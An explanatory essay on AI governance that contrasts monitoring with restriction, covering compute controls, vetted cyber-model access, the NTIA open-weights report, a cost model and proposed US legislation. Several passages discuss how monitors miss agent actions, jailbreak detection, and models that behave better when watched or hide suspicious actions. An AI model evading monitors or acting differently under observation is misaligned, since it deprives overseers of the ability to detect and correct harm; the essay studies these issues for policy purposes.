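# Monitoring AI Systems as a Governance Practice: What Oversight Should Cover and How It Differs from Restriction

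## What is the difference between monitoring AI and restricting it?

Monitoring an AI system means repeatedly collecting information about the system and its effects so that someone can respond to the findings. Restricting it means setting limits in advance, by a rule or a technical measure, on what the system may do, who may use it or whether its maker may release it. Governments and companies mostly use both together, and people often confuse them because a single piece of software or paragraph of law can do some of each.

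Nearly every arrangement involves four parties. A developer trains the model, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service. A deployer, such as a hospital that reads brain scans with the model or a bank that screens loan applications, puts the model to work together with the software, tools and settings around it. Users type the requests or act on the answers. One company can fill several of these roles. It matters which role carries the duty to monitor, because each party sees different things. The hospital sees what happened to the patient but very little of how the model works, while the developer generally knows much more about the model and little about the patient.

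### What counts as monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measurement that continues over time. They use face recognition as an example. In 2018, researchers on the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that performance varied with a person's gender and skin type. A year later, the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found marked demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark count both as periodic audits. They wanted governments to produce such results continuously, because developers keep updating their systems and last year's results may not apply to the current versions.

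NIST's own definition of monitoring is looser about timing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the agency, defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, so a single field study would qualify. The definition is stricter about what is monitored. It covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, in six categories ranging from functionality to large-scale impacts, and leaves out adoption and wider economic trends. Whittlestone and Clark would also have governments track research papers, datasets and spending across the whole sector.

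Neither definition includes acting on the results. That is part of oversight, which is broader than monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when the risk calls for it. Intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The paper's running example is software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a single wrong report, a system designer tracks performance over many scans and retrains the model when it drifts, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. Without the power to take these actions, all three would only be monitoring.

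Many public bodies can evaluate AI models but cannot act on what they find. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

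Openness is also different from transparency. A model is open when its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Transparency means sharing information about a system or its oversight with some audience, which may be the public, a regulator or one auditor. A company that keeps its weights secret can still publish detailed test results, and one that releases them may not tell anyone what data it trained the model on. Open weights make both monitoring and restriction harder, because the developer can't see or switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Officials at the US Commerce Department had to weigh monitoring against restriction in a 2024 report on such models.

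### Binding in advance, or finding out

A restriction limits everyone it covers before anyone has done anything. If a developer stops its public model from writing attack code, neither a criminal nor a security student can get the code from it, whatever their intentions. Monitoring leaves both free to ask for the code but lets someone else know that they did. That knowledge affects conduct only if it leads to a response, such as a closed account, a recall or a prosecution, or if people expect one.

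The expectation of being monitored can change how companies behave. After Gender Shades, IBM updated its systems to display less bias without an order from a regulator, presumably because the results were public and embarrassing. Whittlestone and Clark have this in mind when they write that monitoring gives governments influence as well as information. But IBM is only one of five companies, and the only one whose direct response they record.

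*The Two Boundaries* (2026) criticises attempts to govern AI by watching its behaviour, arguing that a monitor can detect some violations after they occur but cannot prevent them, and that a monitor with the power to block actions is no longer a monitor. This is correct as a point about definitions, but the paper also concludes that monitoring fails, partly because small gaps add up. A 1% gap looks tolerable for a single action, but AI agents take hundreds or thousands of actions per task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of escaping view, the chance that at least one in a hundred escapes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and over a thousand actions it is close to certainty. But most unobserved actions are harmless, and a harmful plan that takes fifty steps gives the monitor fifty chances to notice it. The objection is much stronger where one missed action does irreversible damage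 than where damage builds up slowly.

### Arrangements that do both

Most real schemes combine monitoring and restriction. A part of a scheme is usually a restriction if it stops or burdens people who have done nothing wrong yet, and monitoring if they can carry on and someone merely learns what they are doing.

Identity checks on customers can serve both monitoring and restriction. Banks call them "Know Your Customer" rules, and several proposals would extend them to companies that rent out computing power for training AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classifies these checks as a traceability measure because they mainly show who is using what. The same proposal would also let only verified and approved customers use the computing power that the most advanced models need. Keeping a record of use under a verified name is monitoring, while turning other customers away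 is restriction. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a customer refused by one provider can get around the restriction by splitting the work among several providers or countries. The remedy it discusses is more monitoring, in which each provider counts the chip-hours a customer accumulates and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

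Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions check their customers and report suspicious transactions, which shows that the two practices can be combined at scale. *Beyond Training* (2026) offers this system, which took about thirty years to build, as a model for governing AI use. However, requests to a chatbot are much harder to classify than bank transfers, which have a sender, a recipient and an amount.

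Compulsory logging restricts the party that has to keep the log. A hospital under such a rule may not run the system unrecorded, but its doctors may still ask whatever they asked before. Keeping a log counts as monitoring only if a person or program examines it. Monitoring is also possible without retaining the data. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has designed a scheme for business customers that combines automated checks for misuse with zero data retention, meaning the company does not keep the customer's data.

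The line between monitoring and restriction is least clear with filters. A classifier is an automated filter that labels requests, answers or actions as acceptable or suspect, and whether it serves to monitor or restrict depends on what happens after it applies the label. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan described using classifiers for both purposes. Real-time classifiers detect uses of concern and block them before the user gets an answer. Slower, more powerful classifiers check the traffic offline for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. These only detect, so someone then has to decide what to do. A blocked request can also be used for monitoring if the company keeps a record of the attempt.

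Restriction and monitoring are easier to separate in a licence with reporting conditions. Requiring permission is restriction, requiring reports afterwards is monitoring, and the power to withdraw the licence connects the two. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress in September 2026, has this structure for advanced systems that fall below its outright ban. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that developers of these systems would need federal approval before deployment and that a new agency would monitor the systems at every stage of their life. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

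### Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes

Restrictions need monitoring too, because somebody has to notice when a person breaks one. What to look for depends on what the rule forbids. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, whatever anyone does with it. In software security, it might forbid releasing a model that can write working attack code. A use prohibition covers an application or setting, however capable the system is. It might forbid using a model to break into a computer without the owner's permission. An outcome prohibition covers a harmful result, regardless of design or intent. It might forbid letting an AI system knock out a hospital's network.

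Bans on capabilities, uses and outcomes each require a different kind of detection. A regulator can check for a banned capability by testing the model before release. Detecting a forbidden use requires evidence of conduct from logs, complaints, inspections or police work. Regulators learn of a forbidden outcome through reports of harm, and whoever caused the harm is then liable. A government that bans a capability can't enforce the ban if it has no one able to test models. Ordinary policing won't detect the capability either, because there is no victim to complain until someone uses it.

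Most of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in laws, bills, guidance and strategies restrict conduct: 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Among the rest, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and 14%, or about eight provisions, name an outside monitor. Absolute bans are the least likely to include a means of detection, with 27 of 39 mentioning none. No prohibition defines the level of capability at which it takes effect, so even a regulator with a good test would have no threshold to compare the result against.

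These counts cover only what the texts say, and Schwab and colleagues note that they did not record whether anyone actually looks for breaches. Many absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which seldom specify who will detect breaches because police and complainants already exist. That is a fair reason for the omission in a ban on something like AI-generated sexual images of children, where there are victims and investigators, but it does little to justify it in the capability bans. Only about two in five of those name any detection mechanism, and only one in five is binding.

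The Sanders and Casar bill is unusual in combining a ban on certain AI capabilities with monitoring to detect them. Its proposed agency would look for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks, in the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of any it found.

### One model under four regimes

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and nothing in the model separates the two uses. Such models already exist. Partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for organisations that secure critical software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

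**A ban** would forbid anyone to release a model with this ability above a certain level. It would bind the developer and, through the developer, every possible user, including people who would have used the model to fix flaws. The authorities would learn about the model only from tests before release, because there would be no lawful use to observe. They could act before any outsider had used the model, which is earlier than under any other regime. But if a developer evaded the tests, or released the model from a country with no such law, the authorities might find out only from an attack. Glasswing's count gives some idea of how many flaws a ban could leave undiscovered, though some of them would have come to light without the model and nobody knows how many. Schwab and colleagues found no ban on offensive cyber capability in the civilian rules of their twenty jurisdictions. The nearest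 thing so far is OpenAI's voluntary delay of its Astra model in August 2026 after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Under **vetted access**, the developer withholds an ability from the public but opens it to people it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes generally available models that block most cyber work, and three tiers of access with fewer blocks for approved professionals. OpenAI runs a similar scheme with two tiers, the upper one for models it trained specially for security work. These schemes shut out unapproved users almost completely and set conditions for approved ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to prove their identity, describe their security work and attest to their own safeguards. Individuals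 can get only the lowest tier, and Anthropic reviews each new organisation for the highest tier together with the US government.

Screening applicants helps the developer learn who its customers are and what they intend, but it doesn't show what they go on to do. The programme therefore normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain data so that it can detect misuse. This adds monitoring to the restriction, so the company can narrow or withdraw access later as well as refuse an applicant at the start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers get, separates identity checks, controls on what the model will do, and monitoring. This separation is helpful because a scheme can have strict identity checks but careless monitoring. Meanwhile, honest users do face a burden, and Axios reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates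 across the leading models.

Under **logging with review**, the rules let anyone use the ability but require the company that runs the model to keep the requests, flag suspicious ones automatically and have people read the flags. This regime yields the most information of the four, because reviewers see real requests from real accounts in the order they arrived. Intent is still hard to judge, since a request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whoever owns the program. Reviewers can close the account or warn the software's owner within minutes or days of a request, but by then the attacker may already have the answer. The regime also depends on what the hosting service supports. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags, so Anthropic limits its security programme on that service to customers who hold a special exemption from data retention.

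The lightest regime relies on incident reporting alone. Nobody restricts the model or looks at the requests, and the party named by law has to report only after something has gone wrong. The authorities learn only about harms that somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and chose to report, so they never hear about an intruder who uses the model to find a flaw and leaves undetected. Any action comes after the damage and mainly protects the next target.

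Even that requires a well-designed reporting duty. Schwab and colleagues say such a duty has an addressee, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 working or recommended reporting provisions in their sample, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. India's provisions come closest to covering the flaw-finding model. Guidelines from its national computer emergency team set a six-hour deadline for reporting events that include AI-assisted exploitation. *Beyond Training* cites drug safety as a precedent, because regulators in the United States and the European Union collect reports of adverse reactions to medicines already on sale. However, regulators had to approve those medicines before they could be sold.

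## When is monitoring enough, and when is restriction needed?

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of AI models with open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, drew on 332 public comments for the study and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024.

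*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter by NTIA, compares three options for the government: restrict the publication of model weights, keep evaluating the models and stay ready to respond, or accept or promote openness. NTIA chose continued evaluation. It advised against restricting weights "at this time" but wanted the government to keep the option of doing so for certain classes of model.

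NTIA asked about marginal risk, meaning the risk that published weights add beyond the risk already posed by closed models, smaller models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so the outcome depended on its starting assumption. NTIA started from a long-standing US policy of supporting wide access to digital technology, so it required proof that restrictions were needed. An agency with the opposite starting assumption could have chosen restriction after reading the same comments.

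It recommended a three-step cycle. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research, encouraging audits and disclosures (and compelling them where appropriate), and keeping a set of indicators for each risk. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds that signal when policy may need to change. Finally, it would act, either by restricting access to models or in some other way. As an example of another way, NTIA (2024), a fact sheet issued the same day, gave restricting access to physical materials where the worry is biological weapons. NTIA left the thresholds for later work.

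NTIA wanted to measure, among other things, the lag between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. If the lag is a year, officials have a year to study the capability while a company can still switch it off. They have less time as open developers catch up, and none if the capability appears first in an open model.

NTIA admitted that, under the plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models, unless research and monitoring improved. For open weights that may be too late, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

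Since then, US policy has followed the advice against restricting open weights but done much less about the rest. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published ones. The Trump administration, which had already revoked the Biden order behind the NTIA study, dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights. California passed a transparency law for the most advanced models in 2025 (discussed in Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), but Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

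The government has still intervened to some extent without a statute. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling his "ad hoc crackdown" worse than anything Biden had proposed. NTIA's thresholds were meant to avoid such improvisation by settling in advance what evidence would change the policy.

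### Acting before harm or after it

The economist Steven Shavell described the general problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Society can control a dangerous activity in advance with safety rules, or it can leave people free to act and make them pay for the harm they cause. Liability can also prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay will take care. Shavell argued that four factors determine whether that expectation is a strong enough incentive.

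Liability has the advantage over safety rules when the company knows more than the regulator about the risks and benefits of its activity, since a badly informed regulator will set rules that are too strict or too lax. Liability also costs less to run, because courts only deal with cases in which something went wrong. Safety rules have the advantage when the harm could exceed the company's assets, because the company can't lose more than it owns and has no financial reason to guard against the excess. They also have the advantage when the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because the victims can't tell who hurt them.

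AI scores high on all of these except perhaps the running costs. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to leave them free. But a large cyberattack could cost more than most companies could pay, and the victim may never learn that the intruder used a model, let alone which one. Shavell thought that a full solution would generally use both liability and regulation, in proportions that vary with the activity. Monitoring can change those proportions, because good records strengthen liability by making harm easier to trace, and regulators can use them to learn about the risks and write better rules.

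Shavell's comparison leaves out timing, which David Collingridge addressed in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) with what people now call the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. NTIA's admission about late evidence illustrates this dilemma. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse if the decisions proved wrong, and to keep the technology itself flexible, rather than to ban things early.

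The advice to prefer the choice that is easier to reverse can favour either restriction or permission. A government can lift a restriction on a model, though the people who went without it won't get the lost time back, but it can't undo the publication of the model's weights. With a hosted model, permission is usually easy to reverse, since the company can turn off a feature in an afternoon.

### A rough cost test

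A simple sum brings most of these considerations together. Monitoring is preferable to restriction when

M + λ(H + rT) < B

with all costs in the same unit, say millions of dollars:

- M is the monthly cost of monitoring.
- λ (lambda) is the number of harmful incidents per month if the use stays open.
- H is the harm an incident does before anyone can react.
- r is the further harm per day after that.
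- T is the number of days until someone stops it.
- B is the monthly benefit that people lose under a restriction.

The left side is the cost of allowing the use and monitoring it, and the right side is the cost of restricting it. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume B = 10, M = 1, r = 1 and λ = 0.1 (one incident every ten months).

| Case | H | T | Monthly cost of monitoring plus harm | Cheaper choice when B = 10 |
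|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small immediate harm, quick response | 5 | 20 | 3.5 | Monitoring |
| Large immediate harm, quick response | 500 | 20 | 53 | Restriction |
| Small immediate harm, slow response | 5 | 365 | 38 | Restriction |

A shop's chatbot that misquotes refund terms might belong in the top row. Customers complain and the shop fixes it within three weeks, so monitoring is enough. An attack that disables a hospital network is more like the middle row. A faster response hardly helps, because the monthly cost would still be 51 even if someone stopped the attack the moment it became visible. The bottom row could be a loan-screening tool that wrongly rejects a few applicants every day for a year before anyone compares the figures.

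The systems in the top and bottom rows are equally dangerous and differ only in how long the response takes. With these numbers, monitoring stops being worthwhile when the response takes 85 days. So anyone who says that monitoring is enough for some system is also claiming that an institution will read the results and act on them within about three months.

The sum leaves out at least three things, and each can change the answer.

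It assumes that a restriction works perfectly. In practice people evade restrictions by using a foreign model or a stolen account. If a restriction prevents only some incidents and the rest do the usual damage, then in the large-harm case it is worth having only if it prevents more than about 17% of incidents. That threshold isn't high, but a national rule against a capability that anyone can download from abroad might not meet it.

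It also treats λ as known, which is the worst of the three omissions for large harms. In the large-harm case, monitoring is the better choice only if incidents happen less than about once in five years. If they occur at random and at a steady rate, an observer would need more than fourteen years without one to be 95% confident that they are that rare. Developers replace their models every few months, so nobody will get fourteen years of data on the same risk. In the small-harm case, about eight incident-free months would be enough. People can therefore confirm fairly quickly through monitoring that it is adequate for small and frequent harms, but for rare and very large ones they have to rely on testing and argument. Restriction doesn't solve this problem, because nobody learns the incident rate of a use that isn't allowed.

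The last thing the calculation omits is who bears the harm. Shavell points out that a company can't lose more than its assets. For a company worth 50, the expected cost in the large-harm case is therefore 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 a month, less than the 10 it would lose under a restriction. It will sincerely prefer monitoring, even though the expected cost to everyone together is 53. A company's own judgement that monitoring is enough is less reliable the further the possible harm exceeds what it could pay.

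### Resilience instead of restriction

People who disagree about restriction mostly disagree about these quantities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put most new effort into reducing the damage from incidents. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, "the most neglected component today". For a model that finds software flaws, resilience could mean faster repairs, better backups and hospitals that can work for a week without their network.

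Their main reason is that they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, defences that depend on keeping models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail. Fixing a flaw in a program, however, protects it from every attacker who relied on that flaw, whichever model found it. They also think critics underestimate the downsides of restrictions, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. They grant that slowing things down can provide valuable time.

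*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a failure that appeared only in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A ban on dangerous capabilities would not have prevented this, because the tool had too little capability. To find the failure, someone had to compare the tool's predictions with what happened to the patients.

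The best reply to the resilience position is that resilience may not reduce large harms enough or be built quickly enough. In the large-harm case above, it would have to cut the immediate harm from 500 to below 70, a reduction of 86%, before monitoring became the better choice. That may be possible for cyberattacks, since the same models help defenders, but it is much harder to picture for an engineered epidemic. Resilience also takes years to build, while new models arrive within months, so even its supporters may need restrictions in the meantime. Kapoor and his co-authors allow for that, so their disagreement with people who favour temporary restrictions is smaller than it looks.

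### Keeping the ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) starts from the opposite worry, asking whether governments could still restrain AI if they later wanted to. The paper doesn't argue that they should do so now. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley whose staff have also written about how to halt dangerous AI development.

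Barnett's plan would limit the computing power used to train a model. States would ban training runs above the limit, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that weakens the limit. They would also check on each other. The plan concentrates on training because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

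Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose this ability, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. One of the five is developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and no known method can prove to a rival state that all of them have been deleted.

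Steady improvement in training methods is also almost irreversible. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over four years at the low estimate, or in less than fourteen months at the high one. A limit on computing power that catches every dangerous run this year could miss most of them soon afterwards, and the estimates vary too widely to predict when.

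Barnett therefore disagrees with NTIA, which wanted thresholds for deciding when the government should act. Barnett thinks points of no return are unclear, so governments may recognise one only after passing it, and should take cheap precautions before they have the evidence. These include finding out where existing chips are, building location tracking into new ones, keeping chip manufacture concentrated in a few places, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

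A sceptic can answer that if thresholds are invisible and the absence of warning signs is no comfort, it is hard to say what evidence would ever justify relaxing the precautions. The precautions also have drawbacks. Barnett would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards renting from large data centres, which makes chips easier to track but also makes universities and small firms more dependent on a few cloud companies. Barnett calls the drawbacks relatively small without estimating them. Still, most of the listed precautions are forms of monitoring, and a government that took NTIA's advice seriously would want much of the same information. Chip tracking seems especially worthwhile under either view, because its value doesn't depend on agreeing about how likely a catastrophe is.

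### Evaluators inside the labs and a power to block

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants both monitoring and restriction. He proposes five principles for a law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower overall pace.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the rules Amodei proposes. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to each company's safety practices.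 The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

The power over internal training is the most important part of the plan because it allows intervention before anyone outside has the model. It also at least partly addresses NTIA's problem of late evidence, because an evaluator on site during training can see a dangerous capability emerge months before the public could.

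The speed limit would impose a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. VandeHei and Allen report a suggested length of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, according to Stanton, and has put off training its next model from November to January. Its voluntary wait is presumably shorter than the suggested one because its competitors don't have to wait. Amodei argues that compliance in general must be required by law, because one company that defects is enough to put the public at risk.

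David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to protect itself from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large lab with a single family of models can absorb. Sacks wrote that such a scheme "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

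The objection is right about fixed costs, but how far it applies depends on who the law covers. Amodei's principles cover frontier models and frontier companies, so a firm that adapts a small model for an insurer would be exempt unless Congress defined "frontier" carelessly. Sacks's argument still applies to a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay these costs before it had much revenue. VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models anyone can download and alter carry their own risks. That is true, but it counts against Amodei as much as Sacks, since a law limited to the frontier wouldn't cover those models.

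Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) noticed that Anthropic has an interest here. Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. But Karpf wants the companies to have less power, while Sacks, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, would leave safety to the developers and thinks the fears are "becoming a panic". Sacks's position is awkward when several of those developers are asking for a law because they don't trust each other to be careful. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to read the definitions and exemptions in any bill closely, but it doesn't show that the testing or the waiting period is a bad idea.

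### Banning superintelligence

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar goes furthest. Besides the approval scheme and the monitoring agency, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the new agency had rules in place. It would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

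Anyone who agrees with Scholz does not need the cost test, because if H is the end of humanity, no realistic B outweighs it and nobody could respond afterwards. The case for a ban in advance is very strong, and Barnett's point about copies makes it stronger. The bill would have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but nobody knows how to verify that a model has been destroyed, so the ban has to work before training finishes.

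Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is the most serious. The bill's sponsors recognize this, since they would make international agreements and export controls official US policy, but the pause would begin in the US before any agreement existed. The third reason will do little to persuade people who doubt that companies can build powerful AI safely, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

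The ban's definition is also hard to apply. It would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on which humans and which tasks count, that might include models already on sale. A court would have to decide, with a prison sentence at stake. The other half of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a developer can hardly test for it.

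The politics may soon be a little less hostile to AI legislation. Stanton reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have promised to act on AI. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

### Is monitoring the mild option?

People often describe monitoring as a milder alternative to restriction, and that is accurate for the programme NTIA recommended. Officials can support research, maintain indicators and measure the lag between closed and open models without restricting anyone.

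Monitoring can intrude more than restriction when it has to track individuals. If a school is banned from using cameras to read pupils' emotions, it loses any benefit from them, but nobody has to watch the pupils. Allowing the cameras on condition that the school monitors the results means keeping records on children. In the cost test, the burden of monitoring (M) should therefore include the loss of privacy as well as spending on staff and computers. For some uses, the loss of privacy alone could exceed the benefit (B).

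Barnett's paper makes the same comparison more starkly. As long as nobody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments can monitor only large clusters of chips and let people run existing models freely. Once such a model exists, they would have to monitor how people use AI, even on small clusters that could run a copy. Restricting a few companies early would therefore avoid a great deal of surveillance of everyone else later.

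Even strict restriction requires monitoring. To enforce limits on research, Barnett considers tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. If states came to distrust the devices that monitor chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. This is conceivable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, but it isn't mild. It makes more sense to judge each proposal by whom it burdens and how heavily than to assume that monitoring is lighter than restriction.

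### Is monitoring empty without the power to act?

The cost test supports this claim up to a point. If nobody can stop a harm, T has no limit, and the cost of a continuing harm grows until it far exceeds all the other costs. A monitor who can only watch adds M to the total cost without reducing any other part of it.

But people other than the monitor can act on its findings, even without legal power. Publicity seems to have been enough to make IBM act after Gender Shades. A hospital that learns its sepsis tool misses most cases can stop relying on it. Victims can sue if they have the evidence. Cohen told Newsweek that disclosing errors would affect how companies behave and increase demand for regulation, so findings that nobody can act on now may create the power to act on later ones.

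All of these routes need someone who can respond, has a reason to, and finds out in time. They work tolerably well for products with paying customers but badly for a model still in training, when only a few employees and an evaluator may know about a danger and the company loses money every week it waits. An embedded evaluator without a government behind it can warn the company and, if the terms of access allow, tell the public, but the company still decides whether to stop training. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei was asking for the government to have legal power to block deployments. By November he wanted that power to cover training as well.

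## What should monitoring of an AI system cover?

The sepsis tool's failure showed up in its predictions, but some failures don't. A system can give good answers too slowly to be useful, or give them to staff who ignore them or to an intruder. Anyone who monitors an AI system has to choose what to look at, because the field has no agreed list of what to monitor.

The fullest attempt to answer this question comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, one for 33 federal officials and two that drew about 200 outside experts from companies, universities and civil society. Its staff also collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by category of monitoring and type of difficulty, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

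The paper is a good guide to what people in the field worry about, but it doesn't measure how often those problems occur. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, which is a long time ago for this subject. The six categories still work well as a checklist because each covers a different way for a system to fail.

### NIST's six categories

Functionality monitoring means checking whether the system still works as intended. For software that reads head scans, useful indicators include the share of bleeds it misses, the change in that share since launch, and how much this month's scans differ from those its maker tested it on. The hospital holds most of this information. The main difficulty is finding correct answers, called ground truth, to compare the output with. Doctors may confirm a scan result only weeks later, and perhaps nobody will ever check an AI summary of a long document. Workshop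 participants also wanted thresholds for how far performance can slip before somebody has to act.

Operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across the computers and networks it runs on. It typically tracks response time, hours of downtime and cost per request. The host and the deployer's IT department have these figures, and engineers collected similar ones for ordinary software long before modern AI. But the records are scattered. One request may pass through the deployer's app, a search tool, a filter and the host's model, each with its own log, and someone has to piece the logs together to find out which part failed.

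Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system work together, including whether its output is good enough and whether they can understand what it is doing. A bank could count how often loan officers overrule its screening tool, how often applicants ask to deal with a person, and how long officers spend on each recommendation. An officer who approves a recommendation after two seconds probably hasn't reviewed it. The deployer, in this case the bank, holds these data if it collects them.

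Rao and colleagues list more difficulties here than in any other category. The biggest is that developers can't tell from usage records what users want or who they are. A developer can read a question about drug doses without knowing whether a doctor or a child typed it. Asking users doesn't help much, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and the ones who answer are often unhappy.

Security monitoring checks whether the system is safe from attack and misuse. Indicators include attempts to bypass safeguards, data going to unfamiliar destinations, and signs that the model is trying to evade its monitors. The developer and the host hold most of the monitoring data. The main difficulty is deception, since a model may behave better when it detects monitoring. A fall in suspicious actions may mean that the model has improved or that it has learned to hide them.

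Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows the relevant laws, standards and terms of use. An organisation could track how many users break the terms, how many of those cases lead to action, and which legally required records are missing. The developer and the deployer each hold part of this information. Participants said many organisations don't look for violations by people who adapt their models, even when the result is sexual images of children. Employers also can't see how staff use personal AI accounts for work. Rules that change and differ between countries make compliance harder to monitor.

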